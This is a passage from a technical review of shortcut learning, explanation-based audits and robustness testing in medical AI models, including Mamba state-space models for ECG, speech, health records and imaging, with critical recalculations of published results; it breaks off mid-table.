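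Wagner and colleagues averaged relevance over the 100 ECGs with the strongest prediction for each diagnosis. The most relevant leads and segments agreed well with cardiologists' rules. This is better evidence than a few hand-picked maps, but it could still miss some shortcuts. The strongest predictions probably come from textbook cases, and a model may use a shortcut only when the signs of disease are faint. Averaging by segment also favours features tied to the heartbeat. Electrical hum or the filter setting of one hospital's machine affects the whole recording, so its relevance would be spread thinly over all 24 segments.

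The study also tested whether the networks used whole concepts. The technique compares ECGs with and without some feature to find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates them. It then measures whether a small move in that direction raises the score for the diagnosis. Wagner and colleagues used it to confirm that the networks relied on cardiologists' criteria. An auditor could instead define the concept as "recorded on machine X", which would catch a shortcut that affects the whole recording.

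### Suspected shortcuts in Mamba models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found two suspected shortcuts with MambaLRP. One was in the image model Vim-S, where the heatmap for an everyday photograph highlighted a watermark in Chinese. The other explanation methods missed the watermark or showed only part of it. The finding comes from a single picture, and the paper's main text does not report whether erasing the watermark changes the prediction.

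For the other, they looked at language models trained to recognise medical occupations from short biographies, and counted how many of the five most relevant tokens for each prediction were gendered words, such as "she".

| Model | Share for "Nurse" | Share for "Surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| T5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.042 | 0.001 |

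A share of 0.24 means that an average top five contains more than one gendered word. For Mamba-130M, a gendered word appears in the top five about once every three or four biographies, and for "Nurse" these words were all female. The Mamba models look much less biased than GPT-2, but RoBERTa, which is also a Transformer, has nearly the same share as Mamba-130M, so architecture is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The figures for the three Transformers also come from an earlier study, so differences in method may explain part of the gap.

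A low share doesn't prove that a model ignores gender. The count includes only the top five tokens, and relevance spread over ten uses of "she" might not put any of them in that group. A model can also infer gender from a first name or a women's college. Changing "she" to "he" throughout a biography, and changing the name to match, would directly test whether gender affects the prediction. Because these are biographies of health workers, not patient records, they can't be used to estimate how a clinical Mamba model treats men and women.

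### Changing the suspected feature

In an intervention, the auditor edits the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Unlike a heatmap, the result doesn't depend on the rules of an explanation method.

Interventions can also separate features that occupy the same place. In the tissue images, the hospital's colour lies on the same pixels as the cells, so a heatmap that highlights a cluster of cells doesn't show whether the model used their shape or their colour. Recolouring the image without changing the cells' shape would show which one it used. In a Mamba model, editing the input also captures the effects of selection, which MambaLRP can understate.

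Editing an image can itself change a model's output, so the test needs a control. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" fell while the neural network's output hardly changed, so damage to the picture was not enough to explain the fall. An auditor with only one model could erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control. Adding the feature is just as informative as removing it. If adding the portable machine's mark to healthy X-rays makes the model predict pneumonia, the model can't be using the mark merely as a sign of image quality.

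A program can also search for the edit. A counterfactual explainer looks for a small, realistic change to the input that reverses the prediction. Delzer and Bender describe a ResNet-18 trained to detect smiles in photographs where the watermark was usually bolder if the person was smiling. For one unsmiling face, the explainer left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark more opaque, and the prediction changed to "smiling". The auditor doesn't have to guess the shortcut first, but the method needs a generative model that can produce realistic inputs, and such a model is harder to build for patient histories than for faces.

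### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, simulated the shortage of X-rays of COVID-19 patients early in the pandemic. They combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 from a newer collection on GitHub that included patients with and without the disease. PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained without diagnostic labels, turned each X-ray into a vector, and a simple classifier learned to detect COVID-19 from the vectors.

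Averaged over the two classes, overall accuracy was 88.6%. The classifier was right about every NIH image, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, with false alarms for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. These figures imply that it detected about 90% of the real cases, so its weakness was almost entirely false alarms, which were masked in the overall accuracy because the NIH images were easy to classify.

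The researchers then used BiLRP, a variant of LRP that explains why a model represents two inputs as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the similarity came from text printed on both images. The heatmaps are consistent with the false alarms, but neither is an intervention. The researchers ran an intervention on everyday photographs with the general-purpose model CLIP. Its heatmaps for garbage trucks highlighted a logo in the corner, and adding the logo to every picture in a set of different truck types lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%.

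The shortcut arose during pretraining, before anyone had chosen a diagnosis to predict. PubMedCLIP learned to match images with text, and words printed on the images help with that. Any classifier built on PubMedCLIP's vectors can inherit the shortcut. Some medical Mamba models for EEG and ECG have the same two-stage design, so an audit of one of them should include the pretrained part.

### Dementia in silent recordings

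The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of speech for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. In its recordings, people with and without the disease describe the same picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer for speech, on these recordings and reached 97.2% accuracy. They then removed all the speech, joined the silences together and trained the model on those, which gave 98.9% accuracy.

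The model received the silences joined together, without information on how long each had lasted, so the design mostly rules out the explanation that it detected long pauses, which could be a genuine sign of dementia. Accuracy was 57.3% on silences from a Mandarin collection that used the same picture task. A model trained only on the participants' speech in the Pitt corpus also classified the participants from the interviewer's voice, with 83.1% accuracy.

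The intervention reduced background noise and equalised the volume. Training on the cleaned recordings lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The same cleaning hardly changed the results on the Mandarin recordings, so it probably did not destroy useful speech. The shortcut probably came from a difference in recording conditions between patients and healthy participants.

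Changing the architecture would not have prevented this. Liu and colleagues also gave simple acoustic measurements of the silences to AdaBoost, a much older type of classifier, and it reached 87.6%. An SSM trained on the same recordings would have the same cue at every step.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar problems in five other collections of clinical speech. They trained a classifier (gradient-boosted decision trees) on full recordings and on the parts that a program had identified as non-speech. The table gives their weighted F1 scores with features from wav2vec 2.0. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its best value is 1. The weighted score is the average F1 across classes, weighted by class size.

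| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Non-speech only | Non-speech, noise reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired articulation) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

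Jouaiti and Ma conclude that non-speech often did as well as the full recording. This is clearest for TORGO. For MDVR-KCL, however, the unprocessed non-speech did clearly worse than the full recording with all three feature sets they tried. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its result shows that the site can be identified from the recordings, not that a diagnosis depends on the site.

The depression result is weaker than it looks. About 76% of the participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 score of about 0.66. The classifier scored 0.74 with or without speech, which is not much higher. The test sets were also tiny. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test set of one fifth contains three people. Some of the "non-speech" may have contained quiet or slurred speech that the speech detector missed, and such speech would be a real sign of disease.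 Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they have not identified which cues the classifiers used. However, their test is easy to run and applies directly to ECG and EEG models. An auditor can train a model on only the parts of the signal that should contain no diagnostic information and check whether it still succeeds.

### Treatment codes in patient records

In health records, the easiest shortcuts for a model to learn are often the clinicians' own decisions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics, and the diagnosis code may follow hours later. A model that reads these orders can predict the diagnosis very well by detecting that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

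Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors have started antibiotics for 80 of them and for 45 of the other 900. A model that uses only the antibiotic orders detects 80% of the sepsis cases, gives false alarms for 5% of the other patients and has an AUROC of 0.875. It misses the 20 septic patients who are still untreated, who would gain the most from a warning. If the hospital wants the warning six hours earlier, before any of these orders, the model gives every patient the same score and its AUROC is 0.5.

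An auditor could look for this shortcut by comparing the average relevance of treatment codes with that of symptoms and laboratory results. The auditor could then end each record just before the first order that reveals the clinician's suspicion and run the model again. Deleting only the antibiotic may not be enough, because the blood culture, a transfer to intensive care or a burst of entries within an hour can reveal the same suspicion.

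Treatment codes cause a different problem when someone uses a forecast to choose a treatment. Doctors give strong drugs to very ill patients, so patients on those drugs die more often even if the drugs help. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. A model trained on such records may predict a lower risk of death when someone deletes the drug code. This shows that the model relies on the code, but it would be dangerous to read the change as the effect of stopping the drug. Estimating that effect requires a randomised trial or an analysis that accounts for why doctors chose the drug.

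Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into recurring features, can suggest shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* applies them to a Transformer trained on MIMIC-IV records and uses a language model to describe the features. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) goes further and removes suspect features from ClinicalBERT, a Transformer for clinical text.

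Most of the features the method removes respond either to formatting, such as line breaks and list markers, or to the placeholders that replace names and dates when hospital notes are anonymised. These features may predict outcomes because very ill patients have longer or differently structured notes, but they don't describe the patient's body. During further training, the method subtracts the features' contributions from the network's activations, so the model has to learn without them. For an SSM, the list of features might be hard to reproduce, since the features Young found in a recurrent model hardly overlapped between training runs.

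### Correcting the model

If the shortcut is easy to remove from the data, as with the noise in the Pitt recordings, the simplest correction is to clean the data and retrain. Otherwise the model has to change. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to do this on their ResNet-18 models.

- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common.
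- **Group DRO** trains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever combination has the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction v that represents the shortcut in the network's internal numbers and replaces each image's value along it with a typical shortcut-free value.
- **RR-ClArC** uses the same direction but leaves the numbers alone. It adds a penalty to training, λ(∇f · v)², which grows with the model's sensitivity to the shortcut.
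- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** generates edited images that reverse the model's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The P-ClArC step is x′ = x + v(v·z − v·x), where v has length 1 and z is the average of the images without the shortcut. Suppose the network represents an X-ray with two numbers, 3 for signs of disease and 5 for the mark in the corner, and z is (1, 0.5). With v = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0.5), which removes the mark and leaves the signs of disease intact. If the estimated direction mixes in the disease, as with v = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.12, 1.16), which also removes almost all the signs of disease.

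Ordinary validation would not have revealed that these models needed correcting. One of the tissue models classified 99% of its validation images correctly, but those images contained the same shortcut as the training images. Its accuracy was 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous images from each hospital.

The next table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. In the symmetric sets, each class is paired with a different version of the shortcut, such as a different hospital, in 98% of its examples. In the asymmetric tissue set, the healthy images come equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancerous images come from one hospital.

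| Training images | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

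CFKD had the best average in six of the nine sets. On the asymmetric tissue images, however, it left the average unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst of the four combinations from 42.1% to 36.2%. Unlike the other methods, CFKD had a teacher, a second network that stood in for a human expert and was trained on data without the shortcut. A hospital with such data could train its own model on them directly. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

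The other four methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Group DRO needs them for all training and validation images, and the other three need them for a subset. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, where these were good enough to use, and many of the gains shrank or disappeared. On the asymmetric tissue images, Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst combination from 42.1% to 75.6% with correct labels, but with SpRAy's labels accuracy was 38.6%, lower than with no correction. RR-ClArC improved the follicle model to 79.8% with correct labels, but reached only 68.8% with SpRAy's, below the uncorrected model.

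Choosing among corrected models was also unreliable. In most of the sets, the rarest combinations had two validation images each, so accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model could look corrected because it happened to get both right. DFR was also short of data, usually with 32 images for retraining. The model often classified them all correctly from the start, so it had little to learn from them. DFR's developers recommend retraining on images the model has not seen, but Delzer and Bender did not set any aside because that would have left the other methods with less training data.

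A hospital would therefore do well to collect the rare cases, such as patients with pneumonia whose X-rays lack the mark, before choosing a correction method. It needs these cases to estimate the shortcut's direction, select a model and test the result. It also needs a test separate from the old one, because a properly corrected model may well score lower on the old test than it did before.

### Applying the procedure to a clinical SSM

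None of these studies takes a clinical SSM from explanation to retest. The Mamba results come from photographs and biographies, and they go no further than identifying a suspected shortcut. The speech studies intervene on clinical data but use other types of model, and the comparison of correction methods uses a convolutional network for images.

DFR should transfer easily to a Mamba model because it changes only the last layer. P-ClArC is riskier because even after the auditor removes a ward code's direction halfway up the network, the code can still affect which other entries the earlier layers keep in memory, and that effect carries through to the later layers. The auditor could detect this by replacing the code in the input after the correction and checking whether the prediction still changes.

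ECGs are probably the easiest place to try the whole procedure. Mehari and Strodthoff, who built the S4 model for ECGs, also worked with Wagner on the study, which published its segment maps for all of PTB-XL. An auditor could repeat the wave-height check on the S4 model, average its explanations by segment and by recording device, and edit any feature that differs between devices. The retest would need ECGs in which the device no longer predicts the diagnosis.

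## Do medical imaging models built on Mamba hold up under changed conditions?

A model may fail on scans from another collection because it learned a shortcut, because the new scans are noisier or have thinner slices, or because the experts who drew the reference outlines followed different instructions. Abuzeid, El-Bana and Al-Kabbany (2025), in *XAI-Driven Diagnosis of Generalization Failure in State-Space Cerebrovascular Segmentation Models*, report such a failure and conclude that spurious correlations caused it, but their evidence for that cause is much weaker than their evidence for the failure.

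### A vessel model on outside scans

Abuzeid and colleagues trained U-Mamba to outline the brain's blood vessels in CT angiograms, which are CT scans taken after an injection of contrast agent. U-Mamba compresses a scan in stages and then restores it to full resolution, using blocks that combine convolutions with a Mamba layer. They trained it on scans from an aneurysm collection of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), then tested it on TopCoW, a collection made for outlining the Circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and reference vessels from 0 to 1, fell from 0.860 on RSNA scans to 0.290 on TopCoW.

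| | RSNA | TopCoW |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.860 | 0.290 |
| Slices with a Dice score of 0.4 or less | 1.8% | 43.8% |
| Slice thickness | 1.114 mm | 0.715 mm |
| Background noise (standard deviation) | 2.37 HU | 7.96 HU |
| Mean brightness, soft-tissue range | 41.7 HU | 42.1 HU |
| Mean vessel diameter | 2.43 mm | 2.31 mm |
| Largest vessel diameter | 26.7 mm | 5.9 mm |

TopCoW's slices are 36% thinner and its background noise is 3.4 times as strong. Because the mean brightness hardly differs, the researchers conclude that contrast was not the main problem. However, they compared brightness only between 0 and 80 Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which water is 0. Arteries filled with contrast agent are usually far brighter than that. If a different dose or timing made them dimmer in one collection, this comparison would not have shown it.

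The RSNA score of 0.860 is less certain than it looks. It appears to be based on about 218 slices, 64 of which contain vessels, judging by the reported slice counts and percentages. If the slices are consecutive, they cover about 24 cm, the length of one or two head scans. Abuzeid and colleagues do not say whether they kept these scans out of training. If they did not, the score overstates how well the model would do on new RSNA patients, though probably not by enough to explain a fall to 0.290.

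### What the heatmaps add

To find the cause, the researchers used Seg-XRes-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method for segmentation, and averaged its maps over seven layers of the network. They kept the pixels above 0.3 and compared the resulting region with the true vessels and with the model's own prediction. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The IoU with the true vessels fell from 0.467 on RSNA to 0.102 on TopCoW, while the IoU with the model's prediction fell less, from 0.522 to 0.282. Abuzeid and colleagues call this pattern "the definitive signature of spurious correlation".

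But the pattern could appear whatever caused the errors, because the heatmap explains the model's own prediction and so tends to agree with it even when the prediction is wrong. If a heatmap reproduced the prediction exactly, its IoU with the true vessels would be Dice / (2 − Dice), which gives 0.755 for RSNA and 0.170 for TopCoW. The actual heatmaps reached 62% and 60% of these values, respectively. The formula is only approximate for averages over many scans, but the similar percentages suggest that the fall in the heatmaps' overlap with the true vessels mostly reflects the fall in Dice.

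A program that uses no shortcut could show the same pattern. For example, it might mark every pixel above a certain brightness as a vessel, and brightness is a legitimate cue in an angiogram. In a noisy scan, it would also mark bright specks outside the vessels. A heatmap of its predictions would highlight those specks, so the heatmap would match the predictions but not the anatomy.

The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.2, the two IoU values on TopCoW were 0.055 and 0.091. Both are low, which indicates diffuse attention rather than a shortcut under the researchers' own criteria. They chose 0.3 because it gave the best balance of precision and recall. They also chose the heatmap method partly by its overlap with the true vessels, which was 0.467 on RSNA for the version they used and 0.010 for an older method, Seg-Grad-CAM. Selecting by overlap favours plausible maps over faithful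 ones, as does comparing maps with a radiologist's gaze.

Differences in the labels may explain part of the drop in Dice. TopCoW's reference outlines cover only the Circle of Willis. If the Circle made up 17% of the total vessel volume, a model that perfectly outlined every artery in the head would have a Dice score of only 2 × 17 / (100 + 17) = 0.29. Label differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the researchers counted about half of the TopCoW slices as correctly empty, and a model that marked every visible vessel would have left few slices empty. Still, the RSNA labels range from small perforating arteries to large aneurysms, so some of the "errors" on TopCoW may be real vessels.

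### An experiment that would find the cause

The competing explanations predict different results if someone changes one condition at a time.

1. Make the RSNA scans worse. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 7.6 HU would bring their background noise to TopCoW's level. The patients and labels would stay the same, so any fall in Dice would come from the noise.
2. Make the TopCoW scans more like the training scans, by denoising them and resampling them to 1.114 mm slices, first separately and then together. Resampling averages neighbouring slices, which could by itself lower the noise from 8.0 to about 6.4 HU. To isolate the effect of thickness, the researchers would have to add the lost noise back.
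3. Harmonise the labels. A radiologist could outline the same set of arteries in a sample from both collections, and the researchers could score the model on those arteries only.
4. Train a convolutional network and a Transformer on the same RSNA scans and put them through all the tests.

If the score recovered after the third step, the labels caused the drop. If it recovered after denoising, the model may have used the right features but been unable to detect them in the noise. If all three architectures failed equally, Mamba was not the cause. To claim that the model learned a shortcut, the researchers would also need to intervene on the suspected feature. They could, for example, transfer the noise texture from vessel-free parts of TopCoW scans to vessel-free parts of RSNA scans and see whether the model starts marking vessels there.

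### Noise, blur and missing patches

Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, changed one condition at a time, though on simpler images. They tested MedMamba, an image classifier that combines convolutions with selective scans and is unrelated to the time-series study of the same name. They trained it separately on ten datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of low-resolution medical images, and then degraded the test images. The table gives percent accuracy for five of these datasets.

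| Test set | Undamaged | Weakest noise | Strongest noise | Strongest blur | 25% of patches missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 89.7 | 62.0 | 6.1 | 40.9 | 72.8 |
| DermaMNIST (skin) | 79.4 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 75.0 | 39.8 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 93.3 | 63.0 | 37.5 | 82.4 | 78.5 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 97.6 | 65.4 | 5.5 | 44.0 | 22.5 |
| OrganAMNIST (abdominal CT) | 89.2 | 85.0 | 26.2 | 56.7 | 71.0 |

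The strongest noise reduced accuracy more than the strongest blur in most of the ten datasets. Mild blur did not reduce accuracy on OrganAMNIST. Removing patches lowered accuracy most on blood cells, where it had already fallen to 32.9% with 19% of the patches gone. The researchers suggest that classifying blood cells depends on fine local details. Replacing the patches with a constant value absent from the training data may also have contributed to the drop.

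Some of the noise results look better than they are. On PneumoniaMNIST, accuracy was exactly 37.50% at each of the four strongest noise levels. If the model were still responding to the images, its accuracy should have varied at least slightly with the amount of noise. It probably gave every X-ray the same answer, in which case its accuracy would equal one class's share of the test set. Saber Latibari and colleagues do not list the class counts, but the commonly reported count is 234 normal X-rays out of 624, or 37.5%. If so, the model called every X-ray normal and missed every case of pneumonia.

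Accuracy also stopped changing on other sets, at 66.88% for DermaMNIST, 73.10% for BreastMNIST and 43.50% for RetinaMNIST, which fits the same explanation. DermaMNIST accuracy fell only 12 points under the strongest noise, but a model that gives one answer for every skin lesion has no diagnostic value. It may be as useless as the PathMNIST model, whose accuracy fell to 6.1%. Accuracy for each class, or a table of predicted against true classes, would have shown whether the models were giving one answer for every image.

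The blur results for chest X-rays are harder to explain because accuracy mostly rose as the images got blurrier. Over five levels of increasing blur, it was 61.5%, 58.7%, 63.3%, 73.4% and 82.4%. The model may depend on features that slight blur distorts and strong blur removes, or the test may be faulty. The researchers offer no explanation.

It is also unclear how these noise levels compare with the noise of real scanners, because the study does not give their standard deviations. A hospital couldn't use the results to decide how much noise is acceptable, but it could repeat the procedure at full resolution with noise measured on its own equipment.

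### Worst-case changes and memory faults

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, calculated to cause an error. Saber Latibari and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the model's weights and may change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. On PathMNIST, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 26.3% with a one-step attack and to 10.6% with 20 steps. On PneumoniaMNIST, the 20-step attack reduced accuracy from 93.3% to 0%. Accuracy held up best on OrganAMNIST, at 52.7%.

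These figures measure the damage done by small image changes deliberately chosen to be as harmful as possible. Ordinary scanner noise isn't chosen this way, so the figures don't predict accuracy on a poor-quality X-ray. They matter for security if someone could alter images before the model reads them.

The researchers also simulated memory faults by flipping individual bits in the stored weights. One random flip lowered average accuracy on BloodMNIST from 97.6% to 93.3%, and sixteen lowered it to 28.4%. They then searched for especially harmful flips and found one that alone reduced accuracy to 9.1%. It was in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale. In a 32-bit number, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and a weight that large can overwhelm the network's other values.

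Faults in the first layer and in the SSM components often did more damage than faults in the final classifier. The simulation measured the effects of faults but not how often they occur in hospital computers. The study tested no other architecture, so its attack and fault results do not show that Mamba is more fragile than other architectures.

### Comparison with convolutional networks and Transformers

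Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, compared the three architectures under the same attacks. They trained two convolutional networks, two Transformers and two versions of U-Mamba on each of four collections of 3D scans: two of abdominal CT, one of cardiac MRI, and one of combined CT and PET scans of head and neck cancer.

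A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights. A transfer attack calculates the perturbation on one model and applies it to another. The table gives the average Dice score (0 to 100) and the average points lost. The last two columns are averages calculated from the study's detailed results, and the transfer column uses the attack that transferred best in each collection.

| Model | Type | Dice, clean scans | Loss, white-box | Loss, transfer | Loss, random noise |
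|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Convolutional | 78 | 43 | 31 | 0.8 |
| SegResNet | Convolutional | 82 | 47 | 33 | 1.5 |
| UNETR | Transformer | 73 | 34 | 21 | 0.8 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 78 | 36 | 28 | 1.0 |
| UMamba-B | Mamba | 80 | 44 | 38 | 1.3 |
| UMamba-E | Mamba | 77 | 42 | 39 | 3.0 |

Malik and colleagues rank the Mamba models as the most vulnerable in their abstract. The transfer attack results support this on average, but SegResNet lost the most in the white-box attacks. The ranking also differs between datasets. Under transfer attacks, the U-Mamba models clearly did worst on abdominal CT, but UNet did worst on cardiac MRI, losing 33 points against 29 and 28 for the U-Mamba models. The results are more consistent for the Transformers, especially UNETR, though UNETR also started with the lowest score and so had the least to lose.

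The random-noise column is more relevant to a change of scanner than the attacks are. No model lost more than 3 points on average, and UMamba-B lost slightly less than SegResNet. UMamba-E was the most sensitive, mainly because it lost 5.6 points on the head and neck scans. The two versions of U-Mamba differed too much for the results to support a general claim about Mamba and noise. The results also can't be compared with the vessel study, because the noise probably differed in strength and all the test scans came from the same collections as the training scans.

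Training data may matter as much as architecture. Transfer attacks did less damage to SAM-Med3D, a segmentation model trained on much larger collections, than to the six models trained on one collection each.

Models built on Mamba can perform very differently from one another even when conditions don't change. *MambaVesselNet++* (2025) compares six networks at outlining vessels in photographs of the retina, and both the best and the worst contain Mamba layers. The paper's own model had the highest Dice score, 0.711, and U-Mamba had the lowest, 0.449. TransUNet, which uses a Transformer, scored 0.614. On 3D scans of brain vessels, six networks of three types, including Mamba and Transformer models, all scored between 0.831 and 0.870. A fair comparison of architectures under changed conditions would therefore need several models of each type.

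### How a shift could build up in the state

Two groups have suggested why a selective SSM might be especially sensitive to changes in its input. Guo, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *START*, argue that selection can amplify differences between data sources. In S4, a new scanner changes only the input x, whereas in Mamba it also changes the step size Δ, B and C. An input's immediate contribution to the output is roughly C · Δ · B · x, so if the new scanner raised each of these four factors by 10%, the contribution would rise by 46%.

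The effect on the stored state can be larger because it compounds. A state that keeps 99% of its value at each step still holds 37% after 100 steps. If the new scanner's images led the layer to keep 98% instead, only 13% would remain.

Guo and colleagues also derive an upper limit on a model's error on a new type of data. The limit rises with the distance between the model's internal representations of different data sources, and they show that differences in Δ, B and C can add to this distance at every step. However, reducing the limit does not guarantee a lower error, and in their measurements the distance is only loosely related to accuracy. MixStyle, an existing training method, increased the distance for Δ from 1.48 to 1.73 but still raised accuracy on new data from 89.9% to 90.9%.

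In *DGMamba*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also blame accumulation in the hidden state and add the scan order as a second cause. An image has no natural reading order, so the model reads its patches in a fixed one, such as row by row. Background patches then enter the state between patches of the object, in a pattern that depends on the type of image.

In a 3D scan, slice thickness could have a similar effect. Suppose a model reads a scan slice by slice, and one of its state numbers keeps 90% of its value from each slice to the next. Over 20 mm of a vessel, that number would keep 15% of its value across 18 RSNA slices, but 5% across 28 of the thinner TopCoW slices. A selective layer could compensate with smaller step sizes, but only if it had learned to from scans of varying thickness. Nobody has tested whether this explains the U-Mamba failure. Convolutional networks have a related problem,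 since a filter that spans three slices covers less tissue when the slices are thinner.

### Training methods meant to counter the shift

Both groups tested remedies on photographs and drawings, not on medical images. Their main test set, PACS, contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers train the model on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeating this for each style. Training a model on several sources to work on an unseen one is called domain generalisation.

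DGMamba makes three changes to the image model VMamba.

- It weakens the output of state numbers that the layer retains poorly. If a number keeps less than 25% of its value at a step, the method multiplies its contribution to the output by the fraction kept.
- It shuffles background patches during training, so that the model cannot rely on their order.
- It replaces background patches in the images the model classifies most confidently with patches from other styles.

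Plain VMamba had an accuracy of 89.4% on PACS. The three changes raised this to 90.8%, 90.5% and 90.4% when used separately, and to 91.0% when used together. The combined gain is much smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the changes may largely correct the same errors.

The first change is an odd remedy for accumulation, because it weakens the numbers that fade fastest and leaves the long-lasting ones alone. Long and colleagues reason that a trained model retains information more strongly when it is relevant to the label. But a shortcut is also relevant to the label in the training data, so by the same reasoning the model would retain it and the method would leave it untouched. The other two changes have a similar weakness, because they treat the quarter of the patches with the lowest Grad-CAM scores as background. If a pneumonia model relied on a portable machine's mark, the mark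 would score high and the method would protect it as part of the object.

During training, START finds the patches that have the most influence through Δ, B and C, and changes the mean and spread of their features to resemble those of another image. This is meant to stop the three parameters from depending on visual style. Guo and colleagues describe altering the 75% of patches with the highest scores, but their published formula, taken literally, alters the others, so anyone using the method should check the code. START adds no computing time when the model is in use because it only runs during training.

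The next table gives accuracy in percent on unseen sources, as Guo and colleagues report it.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | VMamba | DGMamba | START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| OfficeHome (objects in four styles) | 66.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.5 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras at four sites) | 46.1 | 56.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |

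Plain VMamba did better than plain ResNet-50 on all four sets. Even if selection amplifies some differences between sources, it did not make this Mamba model handle them worse than the convolutional network did. The comparison isn't tightly controlled, because the ResNet-50 figures come from an earlier study. Differences in training clearly matter, since DGMamba's published result on TerraIncognita is lower than what Guo and colleagues got from VMamba without any remedy.

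START raised VMamba's accuracy by 0.7 to 2 points. On PACS the gain was 1.8 points, and results varied by about half a point between training runs. Changing randomly chosen patches produced about half of the PACS gain, so some of the benefit comes from more varied training images rather than from targeting the selective parameters.

Of these tests, the one with wildlife cameras at different sites is probably the closest to scanners at different hospitals, but the two settings still differ greatly. *Mamba-Sea* (2025) applies sequence augmentation, a related idea, to medical segmentation. Changing the style of internal features may be the wrong fix for the vessel model, because the measured differences were in noise and slice thickness. Training U-Mamba on RSNA scans with varying amounts of added noise and several slice thicknesses would address those differences more directly. TopCoW could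 then be used to choose among the resulting models, as long as the final test used a third collection with the same label definitions.

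## Do models of health records and body signals hold up under changed conditions?

Health records and body signals change in different ways than scans do. Hospitals use different codes, doctors adopt new tests and drugs, and a portable device may record one ECG lead where a hospital machine records twelve. For health records, the most detailed evidence on Mamba comes from comparing different kinds of patients within one institution's data, which covers only some of these changes.

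### Longer patient histories

Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *Context Clues*, trained 16 models on the records of about 2.5 million patients at an academic medical centre. The four architectures were Mamba, Hyena (built on long convolutions), and two Transformers (Llama and an older GPT design). Each model had about 120 million parameters and learned to predict the next entry in a record. Models with the same architecture differed in context length, the number of tokens they could read at once.

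The researchers then tested the models on 14 yes-or-no tasks from EHRSHOT, a benchmark with the records of about 7,000 patients. Three tasks concern hospital operations, such as transfer to intensive care. Five involve predicting whether the next laboratory test result will be abnormal, and six involve predicting whether the patient will receive a particular new diagnosis within a year. For each task, the researchers left the pretrained model unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its output at the last token before the time of prediction.

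Mamba with a 16,384-token context had the highest mean AUROC, 0.807. CLMBR-t-base, the best earlier model on the benchmark, has a 512-token context and scored 0.777. The next table gives every model's mean, calculated from the study's averages for the three groups of tasks.

| Context length | Mamba | Llama | GPT | Hyena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | – | 0.789 | 0.793 | – |
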